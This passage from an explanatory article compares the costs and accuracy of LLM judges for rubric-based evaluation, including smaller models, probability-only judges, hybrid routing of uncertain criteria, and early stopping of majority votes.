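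**A smaller model** can save more than either. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for both input and output. Ten Haiku calls with 200-token replies would cost 0.31 cents even without a cache, about a quarter of the price of one holistic verdict from Opus. Small models tend to have more trouble with a whole rubric, so narrow questions may suit them, but SESSE's two weaker judges were less accurate with narrow questions than with one overall question.

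Models that return only probabilities are cheaper still. Jev takes all the criteria in one request, and its output is free. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, it cost 1.3 cents per 1,000 verdicts, compared with 37 cents for Luna and $4.11 for Gemini judging one criterion per call. Across 27 comparisons with the three LLM judges, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four.

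A developer can also use Jev's verdicts where its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to an LLM judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by replaying their recorded verdicts. With a separate call for each uncertain criterion, the combination matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of nine panels. With whole-rubric calls, it did so on only four, because one uncertain criterion meant paying for a call that covered all of them. Separate calls therefore cost less when only a few criteria have to go to the LLM judge.

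Choosing which answers to spend more on doesn't always work so well. Lail used the spread of mini's scores to decide how many times the full model scored each answer. This reached 74.9% on held-out questions at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while scoring every answer eight times with mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. The spread was only weakly related to whether a verdict was right.

Stopping once one answer has six of ten possible votes saves calls without changing the result, because the remaining votes can't reverse it. If each vote independently has a 70% chance of going to the better answer, the judges need 8.2 calls on average. If they always agree, they need only six, so stopping early saves more when the judges tend to vote the same way. But the calls then have to run one after another or in small groups, which takes longer than sending all ten at once.
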